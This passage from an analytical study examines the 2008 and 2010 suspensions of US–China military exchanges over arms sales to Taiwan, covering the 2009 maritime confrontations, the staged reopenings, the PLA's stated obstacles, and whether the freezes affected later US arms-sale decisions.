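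The meeting shows that a senior American commander could still have contact with the PLA through a civilian forum, though he learned little there. The PLA had been reluctant to take part in this dialogue even when military contacts were open. Kan noted in August 2009 that it had sent only Guan to the first round in Washington that July, and had done so under American pressure. Its behaviour in May 2010 may therefore have been due as much to a general dislike of the forum as to the freeze.

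Gates and Ma both attended the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting of defence officials in Singapore, in June 2010. China had refused to host Gates that year, but both men could attend this meeting because a research institute issued the invitations. In his speech, Gates criticised the PLA for not following up on the two presidents' commitment to better military relations.

The arms sale also forced the Sanya Initiative, an unofficial series of meetings between retired American and Chinese officers, to postpone its 2010 session. Yet the initiative's American leader, the retired admiral Bill Owens, met Xu Caihou in Beijing in May. Owens had argued publicly against the Taiwan Relations Act the previous November. Xu's meeting with him fits Luo Yuan's advice to keep the exchanges that China valued.

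The contacts that continued had little in common except that they were politically easy to maintain. The United States paid for the archive research, other countries took part in the piracy patrols and multilateral meetings, and the May dialogue dealt largely with economics. Other contacts were disrupted despite their humanitarian purpose or usefulness for safety. China cancelled a disaster-relief exchange in 2008, and the maritime talks were delayed.

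### Was the first freeze more complete than the second?

Paal thought that China had stopped all military exchanges in 2008, but that in 2010 it had stopped only those already scheduled. The Washington Times described the suspensions similarly, writing in November 2008 that China had suspended "all" exchanges and in February 2010 that it was cutting off "most" of them.

American officials described the first freeze more narrowly. Admiral Keating, whose Pacific Command ran many of the contacts with the PLA, spoke of "several" cancelled or postponed exchanges in Associated Press' *U.S.-Taiwan arms deal upsets China* (2008). The Pentagon's 2010 report refers to "a number of planned exchanges", and Kan refers to "some". Officials who wanted the relationship to recover had a reason to play down the damage, so their wording does not establish how broad the freeze was.

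The 2008 suspension was not complete. In December 2008 a PLA assistant chief of general staff received the Pentagon official who came to ask for contacts to resume, although he refused the request. In January 2009 PLA representatives held talks on missing servicemen, and the Chinese navy coordinated with American ships. "All" may fairly describe the senior visits and port calls that Qian was talking about in November, but it does not fit military contacts as a whole.

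The second freeze was partial too. The Pentagon wrote in the 2011 edition of *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* that the PLA had "suspended military relations" but that the two sides kept up working-level contact throughout. In July 2010, while the freeze was still on, Kan again described the suspension as covering "some exchanges".

The second freeze seems to have disrupted more than the first, contrary to Paal's ranking. He was writing a day after China announced the second freeze, so he could compare only its wording with the record of the first. By the end of 2010 the second had held up three top-level visits and a full session of the maritime safety talks. The known losses from the first were one general's visit, several port calls and some smaller exchanges. The comparison is tentative, because the Pentagon's published plan for 2010 has no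 known equivalent for the winter of 2008–09, and because the second freeze was bound to disrupt more, being longer and having a fuller calendar. It is much more certain that both freezes stopped only some contacts.

### Encounters at sea, 2009–10

The most serious clashes of these years began four days after the February 2009 policy talks ended. They involved two unarmed American surveillance ships, USNS *Victorious* in the Yellow Sea and USNS *Impeccable* in the South China Sea. Both were outside China's territorial waters but inside the 200-mile zone where Beijing objects to foreign military surveillance.

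The Washington Times (2009) gives the Pentagon's account of the first days. On 4 March a Chinese patrol boat shone a high-powered spotlight on the *Victorious* about 125 miles from the coast. The next day Chinese maritime aircraft flew over the *Victorious* twelve times, and a Chinese warship passed within 100 yards of the *Impeccable*. Two days later another Chinese ship radioed that the *Impeccable* was operating illegally and must leave or "suffer the consequences".

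On 8 March five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable* south of Hainan island. American accounts of the distance from the island range from 60 to 75 miles. According to the Pentagon's statement, reprinted in Fox News' *Raw Data* (2009), two of the vessels came within 50 feet. The *Impeccable* turned its fire hoses on one of them, and the Chinese crew stripped to their underwear and closed to 25 feet. The American captain then radioed that he was leaving. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Maritime Confrontation Highlights Troubled State of China-U.S. Defense Diplomacy*, the Pentagon also said the Chinese ships dropped wood in the *Impeccable*'s path and forced it to make an emergency stop.

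China maintained that it had acted lawfully. The ships belonged to several organisations, including two civilian maritime agencies, and trawlers also took part. Kan considers the operation coordinated because a navy frigate, surveillance aircraft, patrol vessels and intelligence ships took part over the five days.

Both governments then sent more ships. On 10 March, China sent its largest fishery patrol vessel, a converted warship, to the South China Sea. The next day, the American press reported that the destroyer USS *Chung-Hoon* was escorting the surveillance missions. Dennis Blair, the US director of national intelligence, called the dispute the most serious between the two militaries since the 2001 aircraft collision.

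In May Chinese fishing vessels confronted the *Victorious* in the Yellow Sea, and in June a Chinese submarine collided with the sonar array that the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was towing off the Philippines. The collision may have been an accident, since a submarine following a warship can misjudge the length of the ship's tow cable.

In August 2010 the Pentagon reported that it had not seen a repeat of the harassment by fishing vessels of spring 2009. Incidents in 2010 were more often in the air, where several PLA fighters flew unusually close to American military aircraft. At the maritime safety talks in Honolulu on 14–15 October, the American side complained that Chinese ships and aircraft had put American lives at risk in several recent incidents. Neither Kan nor the Pentagon dates these incidents closely enough to show how many fell within the freeze.

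### How the two sides communicated

In March 2009 Washington and Beijing dealt with the *Impeccable* incident through their embassies. The United States protested to the foreign ministry in Beijing and to the Chinese embassy in Washington. Garamone (2009), in *Discussions Aim to Resolve U.S. Ship Incident*, reported that the defence attachés, the officers who represent their armed forces in each embassy, were also holding talks, the American with China's defence ministry and the Chinese with the Pentagon.

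Civilian leaders took up the matter within days. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, was in Washington that week and met Obama and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. Obama stressed the need for military dialogue to prevent further incidents. Clinton and Yang played down the tension, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR 2009). Yang's visit had not been arranged to deal with the incident.

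Nobody is known to have used the defence telephone link during either freeze. Kan records no calls on it, completed or refused, and Gates told reporters on 18 March that he had not used it. Whether the PLA would have answered is therefore unknown, and it is wrong to count the link among the contacts that China cut off. Kan also reports Mullen's remark that the PLA did not agree to use the link until May 2011, when Chen visited Washington. This seems to conflict with Keating's call about earthquake relief in May 2008, unless Mullen meant regular use or use in a crisis.

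Chinese officials had a history of not answering the phone in emergencies. After the collision of April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get the foreign ministry or the PLA to take or return his calls, although he was a retired admiral who had run Pacific Command and knew senior PLA officers personally. China had not suspended any contacts over arms sales at the time.

Ships and aircraft could communicate by radio, but only if both crews were willing to talk. The commander of the US Seventh Fleet said in February 2011 that the PLA Navy ignored ship-to-ship calls in Asia, although it answered them in the Gulf of Aden. Its equipment was similar in both places, but its response depended on the location and what the Americans were doing there.

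### Whether the missing talks mattered

The main evidence for this comes from the maritime safety talks. Their last yearly meeting had been in February 2008, so they were just overdue when the *Impeccable* incident happened. The Pentagon planned a session for the second quarter of 2010, but it was not held until October. American officials believed that regular contact reduced the risk of miscalculation and was most useful when relations were bad. Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral, went further after the March 2009 clashes and proposed a formal agreement on incidents at sea. He thought it would give both sides clear rules and commit China's leaders to avoiding collisions.

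The dates do little to support this argument. Kan records no clash at sea between October 2008 and the end of February 2009, when contacts were most restricted. The first clashes of 2009 came just after a Pentagon delegation had held talks that its leader called "the best set of talks" he had experienced. Those of May and June also came after contacts had reopened. Blair told the Senate in March that China had been growing more aggressive in the South China Sea for two years, so by his account the trend began well before the first freeze.

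Good relations had not prevented close encounters between the US and Chinese navies in the past. In October 2006, between the two phases of the navies' first joint search-and-rescue exercise, a Chinese submarine came within five miles of the carrier *Kitty Hawk* near Okinawa without being detected.

Several analysts concluded that the two governments understood each other well enough but wanted different things. Randy Schriver, a former State Department official, pointed out in March 2009 that the maritime agreement already provided a way to discuss incidents. He thought the PLA cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about making it safer. In *The U.S.-China Spat at Sea*, Swaine (2009) expected the harassment to continue and traced it to differing views of international norms. Kan similarly emphasized conflicting interests, noting that the PLA was trying to push American operations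 farther from China.

The meetings that did take place fit this explanation. At a special session on maritime safety in August 2009, the Chinese side complained about surveillance while the Americans talked about safety and freedom of navigation. In Honolulu in October 2010, the PLA rejected the possibility of accidents. It said that American operations created any risk, so another collision would be the fault of the United States alone. The navy led the Chinese delegation, although part of the American complaint concerned aircraft. The same meeting would probably have achieved little in May.

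Chinese officers were not entirely consistent about the risk of accidents. In an interview that December, Defence Minister Liang Guanglie acknowledged that accidents could lead to military tension, and compared them to a gun going off while someone cleans it. The two militaries may therefore have shared an interest in avoiding accidents, even if the PLA would not admit it in talks.

Missed talks and dangerous encounters might also go together without one causing the other. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asian policy at the State Department during the second freeze, later argued that China deters by keeping an opponent uncertain, so less contact can be an advantage. A military that thinks this way might both avoid safety talks and maneuver close to foreign ships. More frequent encounters during a freeze would then be weak evidence of the talks' value, and the available dates do not show that encounters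 were more frequent.

The freezes delayed some American complaints. In 2010 US commanders had to wait until October for a full meeting with the officers responsible for maritime safety, though they could protest through attachés in the meantime. Nothing in the public record links a particular clash to a cancelled meeting. The talks may still have been useful, because only a handful of encounters became public and none showed what would have happened after a fatal collision.

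## How long the freezes lasted and how they were lifted

China never announced the end of either freeze. Contacts resumed one level at a time, starting with middle-ranking officials and ending with a visit by a defence secretary or top general. Officials and journalists therefore gave different lengths, depending on which meeting they counted. The first freeze lasted just under five months if it ended with the first regular policy talks, but nearly thirteen if it ended with the first top-level visit. By the same measures, the second lasted about eight months or just over eleven.

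### The first reopening

The Pentagon first tried to restore contacts about eleven weeks after the arms sale, when David Sedney, the deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for China, visited Beijing from 17 to 19 December 2008. The PLA turned him down. He also met Zhang Zhijun, a vice minister in the Communist Party's International Department. According to a cable from U.S. Embassy Beijing (2009), Zhang said that China "treasures" its relationship with the United States and asked whether it could expect a "timeframe" for an end to arms sales to Taiwan. Deng Xiaoping had wanted one in 1982, and Reagan had refused. Sedney was in no position to offer one because the president he represented had only a month left in office.

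Obama's inauguration gave China a chance to relent. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton visited Beijing around 20 February 2009 and agreed with Chinese leaders that the two countries should sustain military exchanges. Sedney returned a week later for the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. AFP's *Hope as China, US prepare for military talks* (2009) reported that some observers saw China's invitation as an olive branch to the new president. China did not insist that the US pause its dealings with Taiwan. Minnick's *China, U.S. Resume Mil-to-Mil Talks* (2009), in Defense News, reported that a US military delegation was on the island at the same time to discuss arms sales and closer military relations.

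The two delegation leaders gave very different accounts of the talks of 27–28 February. They had met for 15 hours, according to China Daily (2009), and Sedney found both sides "more frank and more direct" than before. He told reporters that high-level exchanges would follow "very soon" (AFP 2009). His counterpart, Qian Lihua, said that the dialogue did not necessarily mean exchanges had resumed, according to Shanghai Daily. Qian expected the restoration to take a long time, since "not a single obstacle in military ties has been removed so far". The analyst Bonnie Glaser, who reviewed US–China relations quarterly for the Pacific Forum, judged that contacts had partially resumed. *A Good Beginning Is Half Way to Success* (Glaser 2009) also cites an article in a newspaper published by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The article said that China would not hold the more senior Defense Consultative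 Talks until the United States took "concrete measures".

China held those talks less than four months later. In the meantime, the United States did little that the PLA could have wanted. It sent a destroyer to escort its surveillance ships after the *Impeccable* incident. In late March, the Pentagon published its annual report on Chinese military power, which China's defence ministry said could "only add new negative factors" to the restoration of ties.

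Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao first met on 1 April, at the G20 summit in London, and agreed to improve military relations. *China-US military ties gain pace* (Yang, 2009) traces the recovery to that agreement. On 17 April Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, arrived in China for an international fleet review marking the PLA Navy's sixtieth anniversary. He met the Chinese naval commander, Wu Shengli, and the defence minister, Liang Guanglie. Roughead and Wu agreed to disagree about what the law of the sea allows off China's coast.

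The Defense Consultative Talks took place in Beijing on 23–24 June. Michèle Flournoy, the under secretary of defense for policy, led the American side, and General Ma Xiaotian led the Chinese. They agreed on a series of senior visits for the second half of the year. Glaser's *Laying the Groundwork for Greater Cooperation* (2009) reports that China had postponed some of these visits because of the arms sale. The PLA still pressed its complaints. The embassy's cable on the maritime session, U.S. Embassy Beijing's *2009 U.S.-China Defense Consultative Talks (DC), Session 2* (2009), opens with the objection that American surveillance reflected "a Cold War mentality".

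*More Constructive Sino-U.S. Cooperation?*, a Chinese commentary translated by Watching America, took the June talks to mean that military contacts could now resume. The closest thing to an official end to the first freeze came at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue in Washington on 27–28 July, when the two governments stated that they had "resumed" the military relationship and agreed that General Xu Caihou would visit the United States.

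The two militaries kept arguing after exchanges resumed. In August 2009, General George Casey became the first US Army chief of staff to visit China since 1997. His hosts complained about obstacles to military ties and blamed them entirely on the United States. Casey answered that it was hard to build a lasting relationship when the PLA always started by blaming the Americans.

### Xu Caihou's visit and the seven-point consensus

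Xu's visit, from 24 October to 3 November 2009, restored top-level contact. Xu outranked China's defence minister, and Gates, who met him at the Pentagon on 27 October, called him his "counterpart". *Gates Asks Xu to Help Break 'On-Again, Off-Again' Cycle* (Garamone, 2009) reports that Gates considered ending that cycle of primary importance to both countries.

They agreed on a programme that became known as the seven-point consensus. Kan lists its contents:

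- visits in 2010 by Gates, Admiral Mullen and General Chen Bingde
- a search-and-rescue exercise at sea, and exchanges on humanitarian aid and disaster relief
- cooperation in military medicine
- more exchanges between the individual services, such as the two armies
- more exchanges between junior and middle-ranking officers
- cultural and sports exchanges
- more active use of the existing channels for maritime safety

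The list does not include a promise to keep contacts open after an arms sale, which Gates most needed to break the cycle. China announced the second freeze 95 days after the meeting, and it disrupted contacts including the visits in the first point. Zhuang Jianzhong, a Shanghai scholar quoted in Minnick (2009), had thought the seven points promising but expected arms sales and the dispute over China's coastal waters to remain obstacles.

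The PLA gained from Xu's trip without giving up the option to suspend exchanges again. Xu became the first PLA visitor to US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He also toured an aircraft carrier, and at the PLA's request Obama joined one of his meetings for ten minutes.

### The second reopening

Diplomatic contacts recovered quickly in 2010. China postponed US Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg's February meetings but received him in early March. The Pentagon expected military contacts to recover too. Stars and Stripes' *Gates' China approach tests chance for military exchanges* (2010) reported that Gates said on 1 February he was still planning a trip to China. He had hoped to "shield the military-to-military relationship from the political ups and downs".

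The PLA declined to receive US Defense Secretary Robert Gates in June 2010. He responded publicly on 5 June at the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, where he defended arms sales to Taiwan as American policy since 1979 and partly a response to China's military build-up. He also criticised the PLA, implying that its generals were out of step with President Hu Jintao.

Arms sales may not have been the only reason for the refusal. Liang later attributed it to timing. Kan points out that on 20 May South Korea had announced its finding that North Korea sank the warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. China continued to support North Korea, so a visit by the American defence secretary just then would have been awkward, and it may have been convenient to blame Taiwan. In July the PLA also publicly opposed the naval exercises that the United States and South Korea were planning in response to the sinking.

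By early September Ma Xiaotian was speaking positively about military relations in the Chinese press. The Pentagon's spokesman responded on 9 September that Gates was not interested in "engagement for the sake of engagement". Michael Schiffer, by then the deputy assistant secretary for East Asia, still went to Beijing on 27–28 September to discuss the relationship with Qian. The PLA insisted on calling these "working-level" talks, and Qian's side complained during them about the exercises in the Yellow Sea and American policy in the South China Sea. Schiffer also had a meeting at the Taiwan Affairs Office, the civilian body that handles Beijing's policy towards the island.

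The thaw became public in early October. Lobe (2010) reported that, after a month of efforts to restore ties, Gates would meet Liang in Vietnam and China would invite Gates to visit Beijing early in 2011. The two ministers met for 50 minutes in Hanoi on 11 October, at a conference of Asian and Pacific defence ministers, and Gates accepted the invitation. Glaser (2011), in *Friction and Cooperation in Run-up to Hu’s US Visit*, treats the meeting as the first substantive sign that the relationship was resuming. But at a news conference afterwards, Guan Youfei of the Chinese defence ministry still called arms sales "the biggest obstacle" (Radio Free Asia, *Landmark Talks Held*). The maritime safety talks followed in Hawaii on 14–15 October. Minnick (2010), in *U.S., China Get Back to Talking*, reported that analysts doubted relations had really warmed.

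Ma went to Washington for the Defense Consultative Talks on 10 December. He and Flournoy reaffirmed the seven-point consensus and confirmed that Gates and Chen would make their visits in 2011. The Americans gave the PLA the same briefings on their reviews of nuclear, missile defence and space policy as they gave their allies. *Pentagon Talks Advance U.S.-China Military Ties* (Garamone, 2010) reports that Flournoy believed the meeting had really restarted the relationship. She also reported "gradual increases in China's transparency" (Gienger, 2010, *U.S., China Talks Make ‘Step Forward,’ Pentagon Official Says*).

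Gates arrived in Beijing on 9 January 2011. According to the U.S. Army's *Gates*, he and Liang agreed to set up a joint working group on principles and a framework for military relations, and to hold maritime and policy talks in the first half of the year. Gates's main proposal was a strategic dialogue on nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyber warfare. Voice of America (2011) reported that Liang agreed only to "study" it. Liang also warned that continued arms sales would "further disrupt" military relations.

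Glaser (2011), in *Pomp and Substance*, regards this visit as the full restoration of military ties. But at the next policy talks, in April, Chinese officials were reluctant to set a schedule of exchanges for the rest of 2011, possibly because they expected further arms sales to Taiwan.

### Counting the days

In the table, the first freeze starts with the congressional notification on 3 October 2008 and the second with China's announcement on 30 January 2010. The last column gives the share of the 828 days between 3 October 2008 and Gates's arrival in Beijing during which each level of exchange was suspended.

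| Level of contact | First freeze | Second freeze | Share of 828 days closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-level policy meeting | 147 days, to 27 February 2009 | 240 days, to 27 September 2010 | 47 per cent |
| Defense Consultative Talks | 263 days, to 23 June 2009 | 314 days, to 10 December 2010 | 70 per cent |
| Top-level visit | 386 days, to 24 October 2009 | 344 days, to 9 January 2011 | 88 per cent |

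The second freeze lasted 93 and 51 days longer than the first at the two lower levels, but 42 days less at the top level. Top-level visits were open for only 98 days of the whole period, from Xu's arrival to the start of the second freeze. Small changes in the dates make little difference to these figures. Counting from 6 October 2008, when the Pentagon announced the first freeze, would shorten each figure in that freeze's column by three days. The Pentagon's account of the December 2010 talks is dated 9 December, a day earlier than Kan's.

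Contemporary estimates of the second freeze's length were less exact. Radio Free Asia described a ten-month suspension before the Hanoi meeting, while Minnick, writing the same week, put it at nine months. Glaser gave ten months in one quarterly review and nine in the next. The interval from the suspension on 30 January to the Hanoi meeting on 11 October was 254 days, or a little over eight months.

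The choice of which meetings to count affects the figures more. If the Hanoi conversation counts as top-level contact, although neither man was visiting the other's country, the second freeze at that level also lasted 254 days, and the share of the period without such contact falls from 88 per cent to 77. The first freeze is also shorter if visits by the heads of individual services count, because Roughead and Casey both went to China before Xu came to the United States. Hong Kong port calls give the shortest measure, since China let the carrier USS *Nimitz* call there in February 2010, within weeks of announcing the second freeze.

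The percentages also overstate how much contact the freezes prevented, because officials at every level met only intermittently in normal times. The nine rounds of the Defense Consultative Talks up to December 2007 were fifteen months apart on average. The gap spanning the first freeze was between eighteen and nineteen months, and the gap spanning the second was between seventeen and eighteen. By this measure, each freeze delayed the talks by only about three months. The first freeze did not delay the lower-level policy talks. Top-level visits were rarer. Before 2011, American defence secretaries had gone to China in 2000, 2005 and 2007.

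The figures measure access better than they measure the number of meetings lost. For 70 per cent of this period, senior talks had not resumed, so the Pentagon's policy chief could not use them to raise a problem. That would have mattered most in an emergency, when a problem could not wait for the next round.

### The PLA's obstacles

During both reopenings, PLA officers named "obstacles" that they said the United States had to remove. Kan records four that Xu raised in October 2009: arms sales to Taiwan, reconnaissance off China's coast, the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2000, and the Pentagon's yearly report on the PLA. The first three are the same in every account. In Xinhua's version, as summarised in Chinascope's *Xinhua* (2009), the fourth concerned strategic trust, and AsiaNews' *US to start new era of military cooperation with China* also mentions a lack of mutual trust.

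| Obstacle | Position when Gates reached Beijing in January 2011 |
|---|---|
| Arms sales to Taiwan | The United States had notified another $6.4 billion since the first freeze and promised no end to sales |
| Reconnaissance off China's coast | The United States continued it and defended it as lawful |
| Fiscal 2000 defence law | The restrictions on contacts remained in force |
| Pentagon report on the PLA | Congress had renamed and widened it; the Pentagon delivered the 2010 edition late |

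The fiscal 2000 law forbids the defence secretary to authorise contacts that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" of the PLA to twelve areas, including nuclear operations, surveillance and advanced logistics. It exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work. The law probably had little effect on the exchanges that China suspended. In January 2010 Admiral Willard of Pacific Command told a House committee that no current exchange came close to being prohibited by the law. Congress kept the restrictions after the freezes. In May 2011 the House voted to drop a related requirement that the defence secretary certify each year whether any contact has broken the rules, but the final bill kept it, as Kan notes in a later edition.

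There was movement on only one of the obstacles, the report on the PLA. A law of 28 October 2009, the day after Gates met Xu, changed the report's subject from Chinese "military power" to "military and security developments" and added a section on cooperation. The Pentagon submitted the 2010 edition on 16 August, five and a half months after the deadline. In July, five senators had written to Gates to ask for it and for his assurance that White House appointees had not altered it to avoid angering China. The Pentagon blamed the delay on the need to consult other departments.

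The senators' suspicion may have been right, but none of this can easily be called a concession that ended a freeze. The House passed the new title in June 2009, when the first reopening was well advanced, and the conference report on the law also encouraged the Pentagon to look harder at China's psychological, media and legal warfare. The 2010 report appeared while the second freeze was still on. The PLA may have cared somewhat less about the subject afterwards, since the report is not among the obstacles that Kan records Chinese officers raising in May and December 2010.

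At the end of his visit in January 2011, Gates told reporters that the United States could re-examine its arms sales policy if Taiwan's security environment changed and relations between Beijing and Taipei kept improving, but that this would be a long process and was unlikely to happen soon. The remark resembles Reagan's reading of the 1982 communiqué, under which arms sales depended on how China treated Taiwan. Washington had not met either of Qian's demands of November 2008.

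Washington made some smaller gestures. In February 2009, Sedney said that China's emergence as a military power was not a threat to American interests and could be a stabilising force, which was warmer than the language of earlier Pentagon reports. Schiffer's visit to the Taiwan Affairs Office brought Chinese officials responsible for Taiwan into the military relationship, an approach last used under President Clinton. Neither gesture removed an obstacle, and China reopened contacts both times without getting what it had demanded.

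### What brought contacts back

The timing of the reopenings fits the schedule of meetings between the two presidents better than anything else. Sedney's successful talks came a week after Secretary of State Clinton's visit to Beijing and about a month before Obama and Hu first met. Xu left the United States two weeks before the presidents issued their Joint Statement in Beijing. Gates reached Beijing nine days before Hu began his state visit to Washington on 18 January 2011.

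Some of this could be coincidence. Hu's state visit was the eighth meeting between the two presidents in two years, so a reopening on almost any date would have fallen within a few months of one. The evidence for January 2011 is stronger because it includes more than dates. Kan writes that the PLA invited Gates partly to improve the atmosphere for the state visit. After Clinton met China's senior foreign policy official in October, the Chinese embassy cited the need to "create a favorable atmosphere" for the visit, according to Glaser. The order of the two trips also seems to have changed. Lobe reported in October that Gates would go to Beijing shortly after Hu visited Washington. By December both sides expected Gates to go first, which would let Hu arrive with the military dispute apparently settled.

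Hu had good reason to want a smooth visit, which a continued freeze might have spoiled. It was his last to Washington as president, and Beijing's priority was the full ceremony of a state visit, which the Bush administration had denied him in 2006. The Obama administration provided a 21-gun salute and a state dinner, but it did not give him the wording he wanted on Taiwan and other sensitive issues, even though military exchanges had reopened. Chinese negotiators tried to repeat the 2009 Joint Statement's phrase about respecting each other's "core interests," and the Americans refused.

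American persistence had less effect on when contacts resumed. The Pentagon wanted them restored throughout both freezes, so its wishes cannot explain why China agreed in February 2009 rather than December 2008, or in September 2010 rather than June. Persistence did mean that an American official was ready to travel as soon as the PLA was willing. Kan describes critics who thought it also let the PLA use the timing of each resumption as leverage. One policy option Kan sets out for the United States is to make fewer eager requests.

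Tension in Korea probably delayed the second reopening at first and later helped it. The *Cheonan* dispute made a visit by Gates harder in June 2010. North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island on 23 November gave the two militaries an urgent subject for their December talks, where Flournoy and Mullen pressed the PLA to help restrain Pyongyang. The shelling may have helped the reopening continue, but the reopening had begun before it. Schiffer had already been to Beijing, Gates had met Liang and accepted his invitation, and the maritime talks had taken place.

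Resuming exchanges became easier with time, because China had suspended them to protest a particular decision, and the protest lost force as that decision receded. In early 2009 China could also blame George W. Bush, who had left office. It could not do this in 2010 because Obama had approved the sale himself, which may be one reason the first policy meeting took three months longer to arrange.

These explanations are compatible if China's leaders never expected the obstacles to disappear. They could suspend contacts for several months to register their objection, then resume them when a summit made better relations useful. Saunders and Bowie's *US–China military relations* takes a similar view of the longer record. It argues that political relations set the limits of military cooperation, and that the two countries' failure to find a lasting strategic basis for that cooperation contributed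 to the "on-again, off-again" pattern.

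## Whether the freezes changed US decisions on arms sales

The United States went ahead with both arms packages even though China suspended military contacts. But a freeze could still have changed later decisions, and the fear of one could have changed decisions made beforehand. The freezes affected US decisions if Washington would have sold Taiwan more weapons, different weapons, or the same weapons sooner had China never frozen contacts.

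The freezes could have led Washington to cancel a sale, delay it, leave out some of the weapons, or move the announcement to avoid a summit. A freeze can only have caused decisions made after it, so the table lists the decisions that might show an influence beside the suspensions that preceded them. It draws mainly on Kan's history of the sales.

| US decision | When | Earlier Chinese suspensions over arms sales |
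|---|---|---|
| Refusing Taiwan's request for F-16C/D fighters | From mid-2006 | None |
| Holding back eight approved programmes | Late 2007 to October 2008 | Talks and port calls refused in late 2007 |
| Leaving out the submarine design study | October 2008 and January 2010 | Late 2007; by January 2010 also the first freeze |
| Notifying nothing in Obama's first year | January 2009 to January 2010 | First freeze |
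| Holding up three commercial sales | Early 2010 to August 2010 | Second freeze, still under way |
| Upgrading old F-16s instead of selling new ones | September 2011 | Both freezes |
| Notifying nothing for four years | September 2011 to December 2015 | Both freezes, and some postponed exchanges in late 2011 |

China also had other ways to press Washington, such as withholding help with Iran or North Korea. A president who postponed a sale to get that help would have been yielding to that pressure rather than to a freeze in military exchanges.

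### Cancelled sales

Seven of the eight programmes awaiting notification in 2008 eventually went to Congress. They included the Black Hawk helicopters and the rest of the Patriot order, together worth $5.9 billion, which Obama sent to Congress after the first freeze. If the freeze had convinced Washington that such sales were not worth the damage to military ties, these would have been the easiest to drop, because no president had yet announced them. The eighth, the submarine design study, never went to Congress, but Bush had left it out before the freeze began.

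The totals also show no general retreat from arms sales. In September 2011 the Obama administration pointed out that it had notified Congress of $12.25 billion in arms sales in under three years, almost 80 per cent of the $15.6 billion notified in Bush's eight years. The comparison somewhat overstates Obama's willingness to sell relative to Bush's, since Taiwan's legislature had refused to fund several large purchases for much of Bush's presidency. A total could also be high without including the weapons that China most disliked.

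### The hold of 2008

Congress received no notifications of arms sales to Taiwan between 9 November 2007 and 3 October 2008. Kan's list of government-to-government sales shows that this interval was not unusually long.

| Interval between notifications | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| March 2004 – October 2005 | 19 months |
| October 2005 – February 2007 | 16 months |
| November 2007 – October 2008 | 11 months |
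| October 2008 – January 2010 | 16 months |
| January 2010 – September 2011 | 20 months |
| September 2011 – December 2015 | 51 months |

During the two intervals between 2004 and 2007, Taiwan had not agreed to pay for the largest items on offer. Its legislature approved funds for them in December 2007, and the delay after that was in Washington. Deputy Secretary of State John Negroponte told a Senate committee in May 2008 that the administration had taken no further steps since the vote and planned none. In June a Pentagon official, James Shinn, denied that anyone had decided to put the sales "in abeyance".

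Admiral Keating of Pacific Command contradicted Shinn on 16 July, when he told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the lack of significant sales was "administration policy". According to Dawn's *US imposes arms sales freeze on Taiwan*, he said that officials had compared the two sides' military positions and found "no pressing, compelling need" for sales at that moment. Taipei Times (2008) reported that he also cited American military "preeminence" in the region, but that he hedged heavily and that his own command seemed to disagree with the hold. The State Department still denied a freeze. On 17 July it wrote to a congressman that agencies were considering eight "highly complex" programmes, one of which was for aircraft spare parts.

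Keating gave some support to the view that Beijing had caused the delay, saying that Chinese officials had made clear to him their concern over any arms sales to Taiwan. Tellis (2008), writing in The Wall Street Journal three days later, took this as an acknowledgement of Beijing's displeasure and called the hold "mistaken and dangerous". The sequence of events also fits. The Bush administration notified Congress of sales in September and November 2007, China refused maritime talks and port calls, and the notifications stopped. This makes 2008 the best case for a suspension that delayed a sale. However, Keating mentioned China's objections, not lost contacts, and most of the contacts had resumed by February 2008. Washington therefore had little contact left to regain by delaying sales, though it may have feared another suspension.

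A request from Taiwan's own government accounts for part of the delay. Minnick (2008), in *Could US End Arms Sales to Taiwan*, reported that Taipei had asked Washington to stop notifying Congress of arms sales until its talks with Beijing ended on 14 June. President Ma Ying-jeou was reopening a dialogue with the mainland that had been dormant for a decade, and his national security adviser was worried about an arms announcement during the first round. But the request covered only the spring. On 12 July Ma said publicly that Taiwan still considered the weapons important and urgent, and the hold lasted nearly twelve more weeks.

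The military explanation is the weakest. Dennis Blair, a former head of Pacific Command, had visited Taiwan in June and reported that its leaders saw a need to negotiate from strength. On 3 October, less than three months after Keating found no compelling need for sales, the administration notified Congress of $6.5 billion in sales. The military balance had not changed in Taiwan's favour, but the Beijing Olympics were over, Taiwan's talks with the mainland were under way, and Congress was on the last day of a session that had run late because of the bank bailout.

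Taipei's request therefore explains the hold until June, and concern for relations with Beijing is the most likely reason it continued after that. The refusals of late 2007 may have added to that concern, but the October freeze cannot have, because it came after the hold ended. The administration ended the hold without any Chinese promise to keep contacts open.

### Delays after the freezes

Obama had already supported the sales in public, so his year without notifications was a matter of timing. Romberg notes that he endorsed them in his letter congratulating Ma in May 2008 and again when Bush notified the October package, and that senior officials repeated the commitment throughout 2009. A new administration needs time to review sales, and at least one programme in the 2010 package was new, because Taiwan asked for the data-link support only in May 2009. However, the Black Hawks and Patriots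 had been ready since 2008.

The first freeze may have contributed indirectly to this delay. Military contacts resumed in stages during 2009, and a notification in the spring or summer would have put the next stage at risk. By the time General Xu Caihou's visit completed the process in late October, Obama's trip to Beijing was only weeks away. Obama also wanted China's support over Iran, which is how Paal explains the delay. Each of these reasons would have led to a notification soon after the summit, and it came 73 days after the Joint Statement. Officials went ahead with it although they half expected another freeze.

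A smaller, less well-known delay came during the second freeze. From early 2010 the administration held up at least three direct commercial sales, in which an American company sells to Taiwan under a State Department licence. One would support an existing air-defence radar system, and the other two would upgrade the radars on Taiwan's home-built fighters. Such sales usually go to Congress without controversy. In July David Shear, a deputy assistant secretary of state, strongly denied any "hesitancy" to sell arms to Taiwan, and on 10 August the State Department notified Congress of all three sales.

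This wait is the clearest sign of US caution while contacts were suspended, because the sales were routine and nobody has offered a technical reason for it. It is surprising in one respect, since Washington had less to lose from another notification while contacts were already suspended than it would after they resumed. Officials may have wanted to avoid prolonging the freeze or to protect cooperation on other subjects. They stopped waiting about seven weeks before the PLA agreed to its first policy meeting, so they did not give up the sales in exchange for renewed contacts.

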